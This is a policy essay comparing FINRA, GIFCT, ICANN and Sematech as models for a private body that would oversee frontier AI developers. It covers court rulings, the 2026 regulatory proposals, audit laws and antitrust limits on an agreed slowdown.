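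A FINRA-style AI body would have the same gap. If the body in the invented example proposed the three-month delay as a rule, the hospital chain and the patients' charity could both write to the supervising agency before the agency decided. But Company C's exemption would be an individual decision. The charity could not appeal if the body granted the exemption, although C could appeal a refusal.

### What the courts have decided

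Alpine argued that if FINRA is private, it has more government power than a private organisation may hold, and that if it is part of the government, its officers should have been appointed as the Constitution prescribes.

The D.C. Circuit accepted only a narrow part of the first argument. According to *Piecing Alpine Together*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields, the two judges in the majority reasoned that a private body may usually act first and let the SEC review its decision afterwards, because a fine can be repaid or a censure withdrawn. An expulsion could ruin a firm before the SEC reviews it, so in that case the review has to come first. This was a preliminary ruling about Alpine's chances of success, and it left the larger constitutional questions open.

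The third judge, Justin Walker, would have gone much further. He thought that later review by the SEC could not make up for its lack of control over FINRA's investigations, prosecutions and initial decisions.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. FINRA's new rule on expulsions was published the same month. Under the rule, an expulsion doesn't take effect until the SEC has finished any review that the firm requests in time. The rule took effect on filing, without the months of prior review that the day-trading rule went through. The SEC's *Comments on FINRA Rulemaking* includes comments from Alpine's lawyer and from Alpine's affiliate, Scottsdale Capital Advisors. Alpine, which FINRA was trying to expel, had won a new check on FINRA that other brokerages can now use too.

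In April 2026 Judge Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining claims. She held that FINRA is a private organisation and that the SEC's power over its rules and decisions is sufficient. She left one claim, about the right to a jury trial, for an appeals court because her court lacked jurisdiction. A lawyer for Alpine said the firm would appeal.

In another challenge to FINRA, a broker asked the Supreme Court in October to hear a case against its power to impose fines through its own proceedings, according to *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026).

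### What Alpine implies for an AI regulator

These rulings would matter once a private AI body had legal power to keep a model off the American market. Congress would then almost certainly have to give a federal agency the power to overturn the body's decisions. A voluntary body avoids most of the constitutional problem because it exercises no government power, but for the same reason it cannot stop a developer that refuses to cooperate.

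The timing of appeals is harder to settle. The majority in Alpine could separate reversible sanctions from irreversible ones, but with a frontier model the effects may be irreversible whether or not the developer can release it during an appeal. If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them afterwards, and if it has to wait, it may lose months to its rivals that it cannot recover by winning the appeal.

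Congress could allow the body to impose a short hold and require the agency to decide within days or weeks. The deadline would have to be firm. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker who waited four years for the SEC to decide his first appeal and spent ten years in the process altogether. The Alliance wants a court to cancel his penalties, so it has reason to stress the delay, but the dates in Alpine's case also suggest long delays.

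Judge Walker's view would cause much more trouble if the Supreme Court adopted it. An agency that had to direct every investigation as it happened would need nearly as many AI specialists as the private body, so there would be little point in having both.

### The proposals of 2026

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, describes two stages. At first, developers would voluntarily share their models with the standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

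The body would set the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models, and so would largely define its own jurisdiction. It would at first design tests with the laboratories and later write its own, which the laboratories would not see in advance. Hassabis also goes further than the reported plan for the Authority by letting the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary", though he does not say who would decide whether it was necessary.

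The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wants a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. Such people would be well placed to judge whether a test is sound, but they would have no special authority to say how much risk patients should accept in exchange for a new drug. Hassabis does not say who would appoint the independent members. If the laboratories did, the board would be less independent than it appeared.

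According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei and Altman, the heads of the other two leading laboratories, also favoured outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to systems it considered too dangerous.

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, while the AI companies wanted more predictable treatment. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed a release at the government's request.

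The SEC seems an odd choice to supervise two companies that were still privately held. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) explains the choice by citing the SEC's explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But that authority covers securities. A new body could copy the SEC's procedures, but it would probably need a new law before it could bar a model from sale. The plan's funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear.

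The plan had stalled by September. It had too little support in the administration, and Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Competition with China may have contributed, but its effect is hard to judge. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed a strong new Chinese model partly on American demands for government approval, yet Claims Journal says officials worked faster on a clear set of rules because of the same model.

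Nguyen and colleagues accept that a body on FINRA's model reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but would change how it works. Their main recommendation is to separate three jobs that Hassabis gives to one organisation:

- Setting the standards for what counts as safe and tested, which only money from outside the AI industry should pay for.
- Building shared testing tools, which the laboratories could fund and help to staff.
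- Testing the models, which public-interest institutions should do, for example a security research organisation such as RAND together with a civil-rights group.

They also want the companies to sign a single agreement committing several years of funding and of access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that no company can quietly withdraw. The body should certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. Because some test results would be valuable to spies, the body should decide in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the laboratory and which to classify.

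Of the three proposals, only this one reserves places for allied governments and public-interest organisations. It does not specify whether their representatives would vote, and in the invented example, whether C's exemption passed depended on that.

| | Who appoints the board | Who can overrule the body |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Member firms elect some industry governors; the board appoints the public ones | The SEC, and then a federal appeals court |
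| Hassabis's proposal | Unspecified | A federal overseer, which he does not name |
| Treasury-backed plan | Unknown | Probably the SEC, though its role was unclear |
| Nguyen and colleagues' design | Unspecified, with reserved seats for outsiders | Unspecified; they accept reporting to the SEC |

### The case for delegating, and its critics

In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, takes the case for giving private experts this much power seriously but calls it incomplete. The paper's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Supporters argue that government has less AI expertise than the laboratories, that its procedures may be too slow or too arbitrary, and that public institutions are poorly suited to research on the scale that good AI evaluation needs. Other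 countries might also trust an independent evaluator more than they would trust the American government. Frazier responds that audited self-regulation has repeatedly gone wrong and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may underestimate.

The point about expertise partly undermines the model it is meant to support. The SEC can correct FINRA because it employs people who understand brokerage. If no agency understands frontier models, the private body's supervisor will struggle to tell when the body is wrong. Delegation may reduce the number of experts the government needs, but it will still need some. The point about other countries is also doubtful, since Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American industry pays for.

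Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, objects to relying on such a body alone. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he allows self-regulatory organisations a limited role within a wider system of public rules. He worries that a badly designed system will benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

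The 2008 financial crisis is an example, which Nguyen and colleagues also use. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An agency that gave strict ratings could lose customers to a more lenient competitor, and many investors who trusted high ratings on mortgage bonds lost heavily. When a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has the same incentive to be lenient. FINRA largely avoids this problem because a brokerage can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

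Ramzanali and Lenhart also quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which finds "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers even with the SEC's backing. They add that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and builds on nearly a century of federal securities law. Frontier AI has no comparable body of law. A private AI regulator would therefore have to decide many questions that Congress had already settled for FINRA, such as what a company owes the people it might harm.

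Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, is more hostile. Writing in the week of the White House accord, she argued that AI companies want to police themselves and that this would put the people responsible for the race in charge of controlling it. She cited Meta, whose self-governance initiatives from around 2018 seemed to her mostly meant to keep the government away. She would first enforce existing laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection, and she wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

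Defenders of the FINRA model can answer that Khan was mainly attacking a different plan, in which the government would exempt companies from antitrust law and leave most of the rest to them. A body whose rules an agency must approve, and whose tests eventually become compulsory, already includes some of what she asks for.

They can also point out that, without one, the government lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. The hospital chain and the charity could at least read and comment on a draft rule, but they could not take part in those negotiations.

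This is a good argument against the present arrangement, but a weaker one against the alternative Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer, a new federal agency with its own experts. Defenders are right that a private body could start sooner while participation is voluntary. But a private body with the power to block a model would need an act of Congress too, so it may save less time.

### Auditors whom the state licenses or requires

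States have begun with a smaller intervention, using private auditors to check developers. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon begin designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks.

The Illinois measure, SB 315, requires developers to be audited, but they hire their own auditors. This legal duty is stronger than the promise in the White House accord, but auditors still have the temptation that rating agencies had to please the companies that pay them, unless someone also controls how developers choose and pay their auditors.

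Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and could withdraw that status. Californians elect their attorney general, so voters would have some indirect influence over the certifiers. However, a developer with a certified model would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage, so people harmed by the model would lose part of their power to take the developer to court.

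The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. Outsiders could then have complained about a bad audit, but the bill would not have let them demand a new one or see the evidence behind it.

The federal minimum in Trahan's FRONTIER Act would normally let states set stricter requirements. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a draft bill Anthropic shared privately would instead have overridden state laws, including California's, on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. It would also have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. The government could have blocked a dangerous model, but only under conditions so strict that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of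 it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for making audits trustworthy. Auditors would examine a company as a whole, including the models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

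To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for other ways of paying auditors but don't settle on one. Some of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the plan, but the safeguards would restrict those organisations too.

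Under the proposal, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. FINRA's board appoints its own public governors, but the SEC appoints the members of the accounting board. If a public agency appointed the AI body's members as the SEC does, it would control who runs the body as well as its rules.

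Company boards and executives would receive the full audit reports, and regulators would in some cases, but everyone else would get at most a summary or a redacted version. Much of the missing detail would be legitimately confidential, such as how to defeat a model's safeguards. But a patients' charity that disagreed with an auditor's conclusion would have to argue from the summary, and under this plan it would have no right to make the auditor reply.

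## Outside advisers at GIFCT and enforceable community powers at ICANN

Because the planned Standards Authority has no equivalent of the SEC, only the outsiders it admits could check it. Two older technology bodies admitted outsiders on different terms. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which helps online platforms deal with terrorist material, asks outsiders for advice. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet domain names, gave them legal powers over its budget, bylaws and directors.

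### GIFCT's board and its advisers

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017 and made it an independent non-profit in 2020. Its best-known tool is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. When one platform identifies a terrorist video, it can add the hash, and the others can look for copies without exchanging the video. By the end of 2024 the database covered 408,000 images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT (2025).

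A wrong entry in GIFCT's database could affect people who have never heard of GIFCT. For *Human Rights Assessment*, a study for the consultancy BSR, Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) spoke to people whose political posts had been restricted by platforms for using certain terms or naming certain organisations. They treated wrongful removals caused by the database as a risk, but did not establish that any had occurred. They added that GIFCT would probably be unable to see individual cases if they did occur.

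Only companies have votes on GIFCT's operating board, much as only companies control the Frontier Model Forum's board. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold founders' seats, and the wider membership elects up to two more companies each year. GIFCT's *Governance* names Discord and Twitch as the elected members for 2026.

GIFCT's outside advisers sit on its Independent Advisory Committee (IAC). The *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026) provides for 12 to 15 members from civil society and universities, six to eight governments, and two or three international bodies. The governments must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have promised to protect human rights online. Current members include Canada, France, New Zealand, the European Union and the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate.

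The committee writes an annual report on GIFCT's performance and priorities, and can make further recommendations at any time. The board must respond formally. It must also provide summarised minutes of its meetings, and GIFCT's staff share board papers with the committee beforehand. The committee's chair sits on the board without a vote.

The GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee gets information and can expect reasons, which covers most of Bovens's first two stages of accountability. But its *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) acknowledges that the board and staff may ignore its advice as long as they explain why.

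The committee also depends on GIFCT in practical ways. It elects its own chair and proposes new members, but the board endorses both. GIFCT pays the chair and employs the secretariat. Two-thirds of the committee can expel a member whose conduct has become untenable, and the grounds for starting this process include damage to GIFCT's reputation. That clause could discourage members from criticizing GIFCT even if it is never used.

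### What GIFCT did with BSR's advice

GIFCT paid for BSR's assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR consulted about 40 people and organisations besides the member companies, and some of them worried about "consultation theater", in which a body consults for show. Several of the assessment's recommendations were meant to prevent that.

GIFCT adopted the most practical of BSR's recommendations. The committee's annual report and the board's duty to respond both match what BSR proposed, and GIFCT now covers the costs of non-government members who ask for help. BSR also wanted the board and the committee to publish their minutes, with redactions where necessary, but the current terms require only that each send the other a summary.

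The recommendation about votes fared worst. Allison-Hope and colleagues thought that a board of four founding companies could not last. They asked GIFCT to review the matter in two years and consider giving half the votes to civil society and academics. Some interviewees thought board seats would make civil society more committed to GIFCT, while others feared that the companies would capture anyone who took one. Opinion was divided within each group as well as between groups, so the companies were not alone in doubting the idea.

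GIFCT revised its bylaws in 2024, and its members elected Discord and Twitch to the board in December 2025. GIFCT (2025) presented the election as carrying out BSR's advice to expand the board beyond its founders. BSR had said that GIFCT could consider adding other companies, but its main proposal was to give people outside the industry half of the board, and more than four years later they have no votes on it.

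The new seats help smaller platforms but not activists whose videos are removed. The smaller platforms had the same complaint about the founders that Cohere's Aidan Gomez has about the leading AI laboratories.

X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT's board, which shrank to three companies. In August 2024, before the committee reported the departure, BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility* cited a Sunday Times report that members thought X's seat undermined GIFCT because of Hamas material on the platform. That doesn't show that they pushed X out. On the committee, two civil society members rotated off in 2024 and four people joined. In 2025, Ghayda Hassan's term as chair ended and the vice-chair, Jonathan Russell, succeeded her. GIFCT's *2025* (2025) lists Anthropic and TikTok among that year's new member companies, so one of the Standards Authority's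 planned founders already belongs to a body with outside advisers.

The committee made 31 recommendations for 2024 and praised progress on many of them, including the new bylaws and more use of the incident-response system outside the United States. It also complained that many new members were subsidiaries of other companies and that few of the riskier platforms had joined. For 2025 it cut its agenda to three priorities aligned with GIFCT's strategic plan. That may make its advice easier to follow, but advisers who start from the board's plan are less likely to challenge it.

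### How ICANN's outsiders gained legal powers

ICANN is a Californian non-profit founded in 1998. Among other things, it decides which new web address endings, such as .shop, may exist and which companies may run them. Until 2016 it performed its central technical functions under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which could in principle have given the work to someone else.

In 2014 the department announced that it wanted to hand over its role, though not to other governments. Many participants in ICANN's work worried that its board would then answer to nobody, and they insisted on new powers for the community before the contract ended. One draft would have made the community ICANN's sole legal member, with extensive rights under Californian law, but the board objected. The compromise was a "designator", a legal person with the right to appoint and remove directors. ICANN's new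 bylaws, which took effect on 1 October 2016, gave it other powers as well.

The designator is the Empowered Community. Five groups make its decisions:

- the regional registries that distribute internet addresses
- the managers of country domains such as .uk
- the organisation for generic domains such as .com, which includes registries, sellers of domain names, businesses and non-commercial users
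- a committee for individual internet users
- a committee of governments

Some of these people are outsiders only in a loose sense. The companies that run domains pay ICANN and are bound by its contracts, so they are more like FINRA's brokerages than the patients' charity in the invented example. One of the five groups is only for individual users, and non-commercial users share another with the industry.

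| Power of the Empowered Community | Support needed | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | Four groups | One |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | Three groups | One |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | Three groups | One |
| Remove a director chosen by the nominating committee | Three groups | One |
| Remove a director chosen by one of the groups | Three-quarters of that group | Not applicable |
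| Recall the whole board | Four groups | One |

### Rejecting a budget, step by step

If ICANN's board adopts a budget that cuts money for public participation, the budget cannot take effect until the community has had time to reject it.

1. Within 21 days of the board's notice, any individual can petition one of the five groups, and the group decides whether to adopt the petition.
2. That group then has seven days to find a second group that supports it.
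3. If it succeeds, the community has 21 days to hold a public forum, where the board can defend the budget.
4. The groups then have another 21 days to decide. The budget falls if at least four support rejection and no more than one objects.

The whole procedure takes up to 70 days. If the community rejects the budget, ICANN runs on a caretaker budget while the board prepares another, so a veto does not shut down the domain name system.

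An unaffiliated person can start this process, which neither FINRA nor GIFCT allows, but she cannot get far alone. Even if the users' committee adopted her petition and persuaded the governments to support it, rejecting the budget would still require the support of two more groups.

As of 2025, the community does not appear to have rejected a budget or removed a director under these powers. It did use its power of approval in 2017, when it agreed, after a public forum in Johannesburg, to change a fundamental bylaw so that certain complaints moved from one board committee to another. There was little reason to oppose that change, so the vote tested the approval procedure more than the community's ability to constrain the board.

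It is hard to tell why the veto has gone unused. ICANN publishes draft budgets for comment, and its staff may drop unpopular items because they know a veto is possible. Four groups with such different interests may also almost never agree. Probably both are true, and the veto protects the community against a board that offends nearly everyone but does little for one badly treated group.

### The sale of .org

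The hardest public test of ICANN's accountability since the reform involved a decision that the Empowered Community had no power to reject.

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, to the private equity firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. More than ten million addresses end in .org, many belonging to charities and campaign groups. The holders of these addresses feared they would have to pay more, because ICANN had removed the cap on .org prices a few months earlier. Some also feared that a profit-seeking owner would give in more readily to demands to suspend a critic's website.

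The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. The community can reject budgets, plans and bylaw changes, but it cannot reject a consent that ICANN gives under a contract. The community could have threatened to remove directors afterwards, but removing them would not have reversed the change of control.

Campaigners therefore used the means open to anyone. They collected signatures, protested outside ICANN's Los Angeles office and found allies in Congress. ICANN asked the registry for more information and extended its own deadline more than once. On 15 April 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, wrote to ICANN urging it to refuse consent. His office supervises non-profits incorporated in the state, including ICANN, and he made clear that it was prepared to act. The board refused consent on 30 April.

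The board objected that the sale would have replaced a non-profit with a company that answered to investors, and would have left the registry with $360 million of debt. It also doubted that the council Ethos proposed would protect .org's users. Campaigners had made similar arguments for months, so the directors cannot have learned much from the letter. But the letter also raised the threat of a legal fight with an official who had authority over ICANN itself. The timing suggests that this threat mattered a good deal, though only the directors could say whether they would have approved the sale without it.

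The campaigners had the facts and the motive to keep pressing, but they relied on the attorney general for a sanction, much as an audit office relies on a parliament. This arrangement was rather accidental. Most people who use .org addresses cannot vote in California, and another attorney general might have taken no interest. The Internet Society complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator, which it was never meant to be. That complaint has force even for someone who likes the result, since the seller had little way of knowing in advance which standard the board would apply.

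### The Independent Review Process

ICANN also has an Independent Review Process, in which any person or organisation materially affected by an ICANN action can claim that the action broke ICANN's articles or bylaws. Three arbitrators hear the case and can suspend the disputed action until they decide. Their decision binds ICANN, and a court can enforce it. The arbitrators cannot replace the board's reasonable business judgement with their own.

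The dispute over .web shows the limits of enforcement at ICANN. In 2016 a company called Nu Dotco won the right to run .web with a bid of $135 million, using money from Verisign, which runs .com. Afilias, a losing bidder, said this arrangement broke the application rules. In 2021 a panel held that ICANN had violated its bylaws by failing to decide whether Afilias was right. The panel sent that question back to ICANN's board rather than awarding .web to Afilias.

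A panel also ruled on a case that the domain seller Namecheap brought over the removal of the .org price cap. In December 2022, more than three years after the cap was removed, the panel found fault with how ICANN had made the decision.

The process lets outsiders challenge how a private body treated a particular case, a right that Alpine's customers lacked at FINRA. But the claimant has to identify a bylaw that the body broke, not just a decision that seems unwise, and usually has to pay its own lawyers. A charity with a good claim may not be able to afford to bring it.

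### Koppell on answering to everyone

Before any of these reforms, the political scientist Jonathan Koppell had used ICANN to argue that more accountability can make an organisation worse. In *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005) he separated five things that people mean by the word:

- Transparency: the organisation reveals what it did.
- Liability: it faces consequences.
- Controllability: it does what its principal wants.
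- Responsibility: it follows the rules.
- Responsiveness: it meets the needs of the people it serves.

These meanings of accountability can conflict. A body that obeys the government behind it may have to disappoint its users, and one that follows its rules strictly may disappoint both. Koppell thought that an organisation trying to satisfy every meaning at once could swing between them and please nobody, a condition he called "multiple accountabilities disorder".

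In 2000 ICANN let internet users around the world elect five directors, and about 34,000 people voted. It abolished those elections in a reorganisation two years later, partly because critics doubted that so few voters could represent so many users.

An AI consortium could face the same problem. The charity would judge it by whether it prevented harm, the hospitals by whether useful models arrived on time, and a government perhaps by whether it followed instructions. A board trying to satisfy all three might impose a delay in March, exempt half its members in April and restore the delay in May.

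The best reply is that the problem Koppell describes comes more from unsettled standards than from the number of people who can ask questions. ICANN's later design deals with part of that problem. Arbitrators apply the bylaws, the Empowered Community votes on a fixed list of decisions, and high thresholds stop a single angry group from halting the organisation. In the .org case, the users, members of Congress and the attorney general mostly wanted the same thing, and the board reached a clear decision despite answering to all of them.

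The reply is weaker when time is short. If C's exemption had to survive a 70-day procedure before it took effect, most of the three-month delay would be over before C could start. The charity would welcome that, but the same procedure could hold up an urgent safety rule for just as long. An AI consortium could let its board impose a delay immediately but require outside consent to shorten or waive it. The hospitals could fairly object that this builds a preference for caution into the rules, though they would at least know the standard beforehand.

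### What an AI consortium could copy

| Question | GIFCT's advisory committee | ICANN's outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information? | The committee, which receives minutes and board papers | The five groups, which can inspect some records |
| Who can demand answers? | The committee, which is owed a formal response | The community at a forum; affected parties before arbitrators |
| What can they block or change? | Nothing | Budgets, plans and bylaws; actions that break the bylaws |
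| Whom can they remove? | No director | Individual directors or the whole board |
| Who chose them? | Mostly the committee, with the board's endorsement | The groups' own members, and governments |

GIFCT's arrangement is easier to copy, and it would improve on the Standards Authority's reported plan, which has no outside seats. The charity would learn of C's request for an exemption if the board papers mentioned it, and could expect a written reason if the board rejected its advice. The reply would be more useful if the consortium had to publish it, because a board that only has to satisfy 20 advisers in private can give a weak explanation, but even then C could still go ahead with training.

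ICANN's arrangement could stop C, but only if the founders put exemptions on the list of decisions that outsiders can reject. The .org sale shows the risk of leaving an important kind of decision off that list. The founders would also have to decide who the outsiders are. ICANN's five groups already had members, meetings and ways of choosing leaders when they received their powers. People affected by AI have few comparable organisations, and if the developers picked which ones could vote, they would be choosing who could reject their decisions.

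Another difficulty is that members can leave. A company that wants to run a domain ending on the ordinary internet has to deal with ICANN, so it accepts a board that outsiders can dismiss. An AI developer does not depend on a consortium in this way, and might well leave if a coalition of charities and governments removed the chair. Strong outside powers are therefore safer to introduce once membership offers something developers cannot easily get elsewhere.

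ICANN accepted these powers when it wanted the American government to end its oversight. For perhaps two years, ICANN's community could have spoiled the handover by refusing to cooperate, and it used that time to negotiate. GIFCT's advisers had no similar opportunity, because the companies had already founded the organisation and kept all the votes. BSR could only recommend that the companies give some of them up.

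## Conditions on public money and antitrust permission, from Sematech to the 2026 waiver request

ICANN's board agreed to give outsiders powers over it while it still needed its community's cooperation to end American oversight. A government has similar leverage over a group of competitors when they need its money or its legal permission to work together. American chipmakers wanted money in 1987, and AI developers who want to slow down together may need permission because competition law could treat their agreement as illegal.

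### Sematech's federal money and its conditions

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and the Pentagon worried about relying on foreign suppliers. In 1987 fourteen American firms, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded Sematech to improve how they manufactured chips. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million. Public money could cover at most half of the costs.

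Congress attached conditions to the money. Sematech had to consult the Defense Department on a yearly operating plan and hire an independent auditor. An advisory council of 12 people, chaired by a senior Pentagon official, reviewed Sematech's progress every year and reported to the armed services committees of Congress. Five of the 12 came from federal agencies and laboratories. The president appointed the other seven, four of them from the chip industry and its suppliers and one to represent small business. Nobody on the council represented factory workers or people who lived near chip plants.

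The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, checked the private auditor's reports and told the committees whether the reports were accurate and complete. It also studied Sematech's results and concluded in 1992 that such a consortium could improve an industry's technology while protecting public money.

It is hard to find a research decision that these audits reversed. Sematech shifted early on from developing manufacturing processes jointly to helping chipmaking equipment companies, but mainly because its members did not want to show one another their best processes. The audits probably did more to preserve the grant, because they gave Congress some assurance that nobody was wasting the money.

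Outsiders had more success with the appropriation. Chip plants use toxic solvents and gases, and the Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of environmental and community groups, wanted Sematech to develop cleaner processes. The campaign had no seat on the council and no right to an answer from Sematech, so it lobbied Congress, which set aside $10 million of the 1993 grant for environmental work. The campaign could change what Sematech did because the members of Congress who controlled the grant were accountable to voters.

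Smaller chipmakers were less happy. T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, complained that taxpayers were subsidising his larger rivals.

### What happened to research spending, and to oversight

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), tested two ideas about how Sematech affected its members' research spending. Total spending should have risen if Sematech committed members to research they would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if it let them share results and avoid repeating one another's work. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chipmakers before and after 1987, and estimated that membership cut the firms' combined research spending by about $300 million a year.

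That result fits sharing better than commitment. It also suggests that members had good reason to pay for Sematech themselves, so the federal grant may have produced little extra research. The estimate is not proof, because firms chose whether to join and members may have differed from non-members in other ways. But if it is roughly right, the conditions on the grant may have been among the more useful things the public got for its money.

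A similar fall in spending would be more worrying in AI safety. Repeating a rival's work on chip manufacturing is mostly waste, but two laboratories that separately test for the same danger may catch each other's mistakes.

The federal grant ended in 1996, after Sematech's board decided the consortium could do without the money. The advisory council and the GAO's reviews had both depended on the grant. Afterwards Sematech answered to its members and, like any other joint venture, to the antitrust agencies and courts. Environmental campaigners could still write to Sematech, but they could no longer ask Congress to redirect its budget.

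### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or cut output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

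A court could treat an agreed AI slowdown as a per se violation because it limits output. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification would probably not save the agreement in that case. According to the firm, companies that promise to slow down collectively take a much larger risk than companies that invest in safety research together but set their own timetables.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and claimed that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that anyone who thinks otherwise about a particular industry should take the argument to Congress. AI developers who say that racing one another is dangerous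 make a fairly similar argument.

Courts have been more lenient toward private bodies that write safety standards, provided that members' commercial interests do not decide the outcome. In a 1988 case, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model code. The Supreme Court refused to protect the manufacturers from an antitrust claim. A fair procedure that includes people from outside the industry therefore benefits companies as well as the public, because it helps show that a rule is about safety.

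### What the cooperative research law protects

In 1984 Congress passed a law to encourage joint research, and in 1993 it extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under this law a court must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages, not the usual three times that amount. The agencies publish a short notice, so outsiders at least learn that the venture exists and who belongs to it.

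The law would cover three developers who opened a joint laboratory to study how AI agents escape from test environments. It probably would not cover their promise to postpone new models. The definition of a joint venture excludes restrictions on members' other research unless they are reasonably needed to prevent misuse of the venture's confidential information. Holland & Knight therefore describes the protection as partial.

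In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that write voluntary standards. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal and decisions by consensus. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no outside seats, so it would struggle to meet that test. It would gain rather little by adding them, though, because the law protects the organisation and not the companies that take part in it.

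### Section 708, step by step

The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further. The president uses it mainly to direct industry towards defence needs, but section 708 also gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under an agreement that the government has started, approved and supervised. According to the U.S. Code, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can delegate the next steps to officials whom the Senate has confirmed. Before consulting any company, such an official must normally consult the attorney general and the FTC, and needs the attorney general's approval.
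2. The official issues rules for making and carrying out agreements. Interested people can petition to change them.
3. Companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official chairs and that the attorney general and the FTC's chair, or their delegates, attend. The official announces each meeting at least seven days ahead. Anyone interested can send written comments and can attend, unless the official closes the meeting for a reason that the open-meetings law allows. Somebody makes a verbatim transcript.
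4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose, and must publish that finding.
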